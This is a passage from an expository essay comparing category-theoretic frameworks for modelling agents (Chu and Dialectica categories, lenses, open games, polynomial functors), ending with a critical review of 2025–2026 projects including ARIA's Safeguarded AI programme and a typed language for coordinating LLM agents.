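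Outcomes in Chu(W) must match exactly, so resurfacing the driver's highway left no morphism from her old frame to her new one. Valeria de Paiva's Dialectica categories relax this. She developed them in the late 1980s from a proof that Kurt Gödel had published in the journal *Dialectica*, and found that they model linear logic. De Paiva (2007), in *Dialectica and Chu Constructions*, explains that the two constructions have the same objects but different maps. In the version closest to Chu(W), a map from C to D still consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F to E, but the worlds have an order and the condition becomes

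a·h(f) ≤ g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

If the order ranks worlds by how good they are for the agent, then for each option C's agent has, D's agent has one that does at least as well. The driver's old frame therefore has a map to her new one. Unlike maps with a fixed tolerance, these maps compose, because one improvement followed by another is still an improvement. They preserve guarantees of "at least 5" but not of "exactly 5". Every morphism in Chu(W) satisfies this weaker condition, and the two conditions are the same if no world ranks above any other.

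We have to add an order on worlds to the frame, and two people may rank the same worlds differently. Adding the order also changes the symmetry between agent and environment. De Paiva shows that when the only outcomes are true and false, we have to swap them as well as transpose the matrix to get the dual. In terms of agents, the environment becomes an opponent who succeeds whenever the agent fails, which fits a game like chess better than an indifferent environment like the weather.

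The choice of category also changes how teams are modelled. In the button example, sixteen pairs of functions could describe the environment of Alice and Bob's team, and the tensor in Chu(W) keeps only the two that agree on the result. *Dialectica Categories over Heyting Algebras* (Bloomfield, Jipsen and de Paiva, 2026) sets out the Dialectica tensor, which keeps all sixteen and counts a result as a success only if both frames give a success. In fourteen of these environments, some combination of choices leads to the button being pressed in one frame but not in the other. Exact matching makes it harder to compare two drivers, but it also ensures that both teammates' frames give the same world.

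### Letting the environment react

De Paiva's original version changes the backward function too. It now takes the agent's option as an extra input, so h goes from A × F to E, and the condition is

a·h(a, f) ≤ g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

When we translate D's environment into C's, we can now choose a different environment option for each action C's agent might take, so the environment can react to the agent.

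We can see the effect in a game in which an agent and its environment each pick one of n numbers and the agent succeeds if they match. Bloomfield and colleagues use these games, without the interpretation, to compare the two Dialectica versions, which they call G and D. The results for two and three numbers are:

| Category | Condition | Map from three numbers to two? | Map from two numbers to three? |
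|---|---|---|---|
| Chu(W) | a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f | no | no |
| Dialectica, G | a·h(f) ≤ g(a)⋆f | yes | no |
| Dialectica, D | a·h(a, f) ≤ g(a)⋆f | yes | yes |

G gives the most intuitive answer, because matching one of two numbers is easier than matching one of three. The games are not comparable in Chu(W). They are equivalent in D, since an environment that reacts to the agent can always avoid a match.

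Bloomfield and colleagues prove a more general result about D. If we treat two objects as the same whenever there are maps in both directions, only four remain. One has no agent options, and another has agent options but no environment options. The other two have options on both sides and differ only in whether the agent can guarantee success. (The proof requires picking a winning reply to every agent option at once, and the theorem is equivalent to the Axiom of Choice, which permits such picks in infinite cases.) In G, infinitely many objects remain distinct, including all the matching games. This difference affects which rules of logic hold. Contraction, which lets us use one premise twice, holds in D when the underlying category is the ordered structure that Bloomfield and colleagues study, but it can fail in G.

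Something similar happens if we keep exact outcomes but let the backward function depend on the agent's option. A map from C to D then exists exactly when, for each row of C, some row of D contains only worlds from that row. This is also the condition for D's agent to be able to ensure everything that C's agent can. The two 2×2 frames that had the same ensurable sets but no morphism between them now have maps in both directions. So Chu(W) can distinguish them only because its backward function doesn't depend on the agent's option.

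Chu and Dialectica categories are both special cases of a general construction given in *The 2-Chu-Dialectica construction and the polycategory of multivariable adjunctions* (2018). A theorist who adopts this construction still has to decide which case describes agents.

### Agents as maps

A lens is a pair of functions that programmers use to read and update part of a larger data structure. The objects in the category of lenses are pairs of sets, and a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of

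v from X to Y, and u from X × R to S.

According to *Coherence for lenses and open games* (2017), v gives a view of the part and u carries a change in the part back to the whole. For an agent, X can contain what it observes, Y what it does, and R what it gets in return. The function u determines what the agent sends back to the source of its observation. Lenses place no condition on outcomes, which Hedges (2019) explains in *The game semantics of game theory* by treating them as a Dialectica category with only one truth value, where the condition always holds.

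Suppose Alice looks at the sky and advises Bob, who decides whether to take the umbrella. If Alice's lens is (v₀, u₀) and Bob's is (v₁, u₁), the backward part of the composite is

u(x, q) = u₀(x, u₁(v₀(x), q)).

When a result q comes back, Bob bases his feedback to Alice on q and her advice, and she interprets that feedback in light of the sky she saw. Composing lenses connects two agents, unlike a morphism between frames, which compares them.

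Jules Hedges and others built *open games* from lenses. An open game has a set of strategies, a function that assigns a lens to each strategy, and a rule that specifies which strategies are in equilibrium in which contexts. A context consists of an initial observation x and a function k that gives the payoff for each action. For a single decision, a strategy σ is a function from observations to actions, and it is in equilibrium when

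k(σ(x)) ≥ k(y) for every action y.

If a person can see the sky before deciding whether to carry an umbrella, they have four strategies, which match the rows of the 4×2 frame. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 2 in rain and 1 in sun, and not carrying one is worth 0 in rain and 2 in sun. Always carrying the umbrella is in equilibrium when it rains, because the equilibrium condition depends only on the action taken. Carrying it exactly when it rains is the only strategy in equilibrium in both kinds of weather. Open games therefore include the goals that frames leave out, but they require us to specify the observations in advance, whereas Garrabrant wanted to derive them.

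They do contain an agent–environment split. Hedges treats the game as a system that its players control jointly, and the context as the game's environment. He quotes an older example in which Tom, Tim and Tony are talking in a room. Tom is the system from his own point of view and part of the environment from Tim's, so the boundary depends on the point of view, as it does in Garrabrant's theory.

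The main theorem about open games is that they form a category in which we can play them one after another or side by side. *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (2021) proves this using lenses, treating games as the same if they differ only in how their strategies are labelled. The category improves how we assemble large games, not what we predict about them. *Coherence for lenses and open games* finds the same best responses as ordinary game theory in small examples with simultaneous and sequential moves.

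Open games are morphisms, so they are easy to connect to each other, but there is no obvious way to compare them. *Morphisms of open games* (Hedges, 2017) therefore uses a double category, which has two kinds of maps between its objects. One kind is open games and the other is lenses, and a further layer of maps relates the games to each other.

Lenses also lack the symmetry of frames, because the backward function can use the forward state but the forward function can't use the backward state. Hedges restored a form of duality by replacing lenses with computable processes that may never finish. In the resulting version of matching pennies, each player can make their move depend on the other's, and the game may deadlock while both wait. Garrabrant had hoped to find a better way to model agents who each decide by predicting the other. Hedges's category can at least describe such agents, but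 they deadlock without reaching a decision.

### Interfaces that depend on what the agent does

In a lens, the set of inputs an agent can receive is fixed. Spivak (2022), in *Dynamic Interfaces and Arrangements*, points out that we take in more with our eyes open than closed, and that a car's GPS stops receiving in a tunnel. *Polynomial functors* represent interfaces whose possible inputs change in this way. Niu and Spivak (2023), in *Polynomial Functors*, describe one as a collection of *positions*, each with its own collection of *directions*. We can think of a position as what an agent currently shows or does, and of its directions as the inputs the agent can receive in that position.

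If p has positions I and q has positions J, a map from p to q consists of a function φ from I to J and, for each position i in I,

a function from q[φ(i)] to p[i],

where p[i] is the set of directions at i. Positions go forward and directions go backward, and there may be a different backward function for each position. Lenses are the special case in which every position has the same directions.

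We can write such an interface as a polynomial. A person standing at a window sees rain or sun, then goes outside with or without an umbrella and from then on receives only one uninformative signal. Standing at the window is a position with two directions, and being outside with or without an umbrella gives two positions with one direction each, so the polynomial is y² + 2y. If the person leaves the window after one look and stays outside, there are four ways to respond to what they see. An environment for this interface is a map from the polynomial to y, which picks one direction for each position. There are two such maps, one for rain and one for sun. The four responses and two environments are the rows and columns of the umbrella frame. Without the window, the polynomial becomes 3y and only two rows remain.

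Some combinations of interfaces can then be computed with ordinary algebra. Suppose Alice's interface is 5y⁴ (five positions with four directions each) and Bob's is 6y³. Their product is 30y⁷, an interface that shows a position of each and receives an input from either. Their tensor, which receives an input from both, is 30y¹². The product follows the same pattern as the product of frames, where the agent's options multiply and the environment's add.

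Polynomials describe changing access to information more directly than frames, whose rows have to be complete plans. However, we have to specify what an agent can receive when we choose the exponents, so we can't use the theory to discover what the agent observes. Interpretations also vary. For example, in *Dynamic Arrangements in Economic Theory* (2023), positions are problems and directions are their solutions.

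### Relations that preserve probability

Stuart Armstrong defined a different category, whose objects are generalised models. A generalised model is a set of features, such as the weather and what someone is carrying, with a probability distribution over the worlds those features describe. A morphism between two models is a relation between their worlds under which any set of worlds in either model is no more probable than the set of worlds related to it in the other.

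Armstrong also treats frames as generalised models. One way to do this is to use the agent's option, the environment's option and the resulting world as features, and assign zero probability to any combination that doesn't occur in the matrix. We can then combine the forward function g and the backward function h of a morphism between frames into a single relation, which links a and h(f) in the first frame to g(a) and f in the second.

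But the probabilities make the comparison much stricter. In the morphism from the person who can't see the sky to the one who can, nothing in the first frame corresponds to the policies "carry exactly when it rains" and "carry exactly when it is sunny", so both must have probability zero. The relation is therefore a morphism only if the person who can see the sky never uses what they see. Maps like these are suited to comparing two descriptions of what happens, while morphisms between frames compare what two agents could do.

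### The general case and its doubters

David Spivak, who helped to organise the summit, makes a more general argument for category theory than the summit's report does. In his 2022 talk, he describes each field of mathematics as an accounting system. Arithmetic keeps track of quantities, probability keeps track of likelihoods, and category theory keeps track of structure, turning analogies into objects we can work with. He uses polynomial functors to keep track of interfaces and how systems connect through them. Connected systems form a system with its own interface, so we can nest them to any depth, as a computer nests transistors in logic gates.

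Spivak compares the benefit to that of Hindu–Arabic numerals, which make it much easier to multiply 14 by 6 than XIV by VI. He reports that he and Brandon Shapiro found the same structure in deep learning, prediction markets and strategic games, where the information flowing through a system changes its connections. Sophie Libkind helped add a fourth example from the theory of learning in the brain.

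The comparison with numerals is good because we can check it. Anyone who multiplies a few numbers in both systems can see which is easier. Finding a structure common to deep learning and prediction markets is only the first step. A shared description of them would pass the same test if it let us apply a result about one to the other.

Some people who tried to apply category theory to questions about agency were less confident. One had trouble representing abstractions such as Poisson's equation, which describes both gravity and static electricity, and wasn't sure that relations between objects could capture everything such an abstraction means. Another, who likes category theory, hoped it would eventually lead to serious insights into agency but thought they were still a long way off. These informal remarks don't show that the approach can't work. But the first is a real problem for Spivak's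 argument, since a language for analogies ought to make a familiar one easy to state.

A result from Bloomfield and colleagues also complicates the argument. They replaced general categories with ordered sets, partly to help logicians who don't use category theory. In this simpler setting, they found an explicit partner for one of de Paiva's constructions. De Paiva had said the construction didn't seem to have an easy one. Bloomfield and colleagues knew what to look for from category theory, but they needed only ordinary algebra to find it.

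### Work from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent investment in this kind of mathematics is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency under David Dalrymple. It aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses mathematical proofs and models of the world to limit the risks from other AI agents. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) lists the category theory projects it funds. The closest to our subject is David Jaz Myers's project with Spivak, Libkind and others on double categorical systems theory. The team plans to help experts and computers model the environment in which an autonomous AI system will operate, and to verify that the system is safe and reliable.

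This separates an agent from its environment, although engineers would choose the boundary for a particular system. The project description that Baez quotes contains aims but no theorems, so it doesn't yet show whether simpler mathematics would have been enough.

In *Rethinking AI*, Mahadevan (2026) proposes replacing functions with functors as the foundation for AI. The objects in one of his categories are Markov decision processes whose state the agent can see, and the maps simplify these processes while preserving which policies are best. Each object contains the standard division between an agent's actions and the world's response, but the maps compare whole decision problems and don't move that boundary.

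Mahadevan cites a result that seems to depend on functors. In 2002, Jon Kleinberg proved that no method of sorting points into clusters can satisfy three natural conditions at once, such as giving the same clusters when all distances double. According to Mahadevan, Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli resolved this by requiring the method to be a functor. Kleinberg's theorem is still true, so they must have changed the conditions. The change may well be an improvement, and the result is a better argument for categories than restating known facts in categorical terms, but it concerns clusters rather than agents.

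The most practical of these projects is plumbing, a programming language for connecting AI agents based on large language models (Waites, 2026, *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*). Each agent is a map with typed inputs and outputs, and a compiler checks that the connections fit before the agents run. A group of connected agents is also a map, so we can draw the boundary around one agent or a whole team. Waites considered modelling an agent's memory with lenses but thought this was the wrong level of abstraction for engineering. He treats agents as opaque processes instead, so the language has no set of options and no possible worlds, and we can't use it to work out what an agent can ensure.

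Waites reports working software and no new theorem about agents. The software's type checks resemble those in ordinary programming languages, and he notes that other tools already check the types of an agent's inputs and outputs. Categories add a systematic way to extend such checks to the whole network, but the checks cover only the network's form. In one example, two agents debate until a judge is satisfied, and the judge can make them less adventurous as the debate continues. Waites says that whether this leads to agreement is a research question.

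Waites's other main example shows how little we can learn from the types about what an agent knows. One agent writes a cover letter from an applicant's CV, a second checks it for accuracy, and a third, the critic, judges whether it is persuasive without seeing the CV. Waites says that the types enforce this separation. But the checker also sends the critic a written commentary, and the types don't prevent it from quoting the CV there. If the checker does so reliably, the critic can make its score depend on what the CV contains, which is what observing the CV means in a Cartesian frame.
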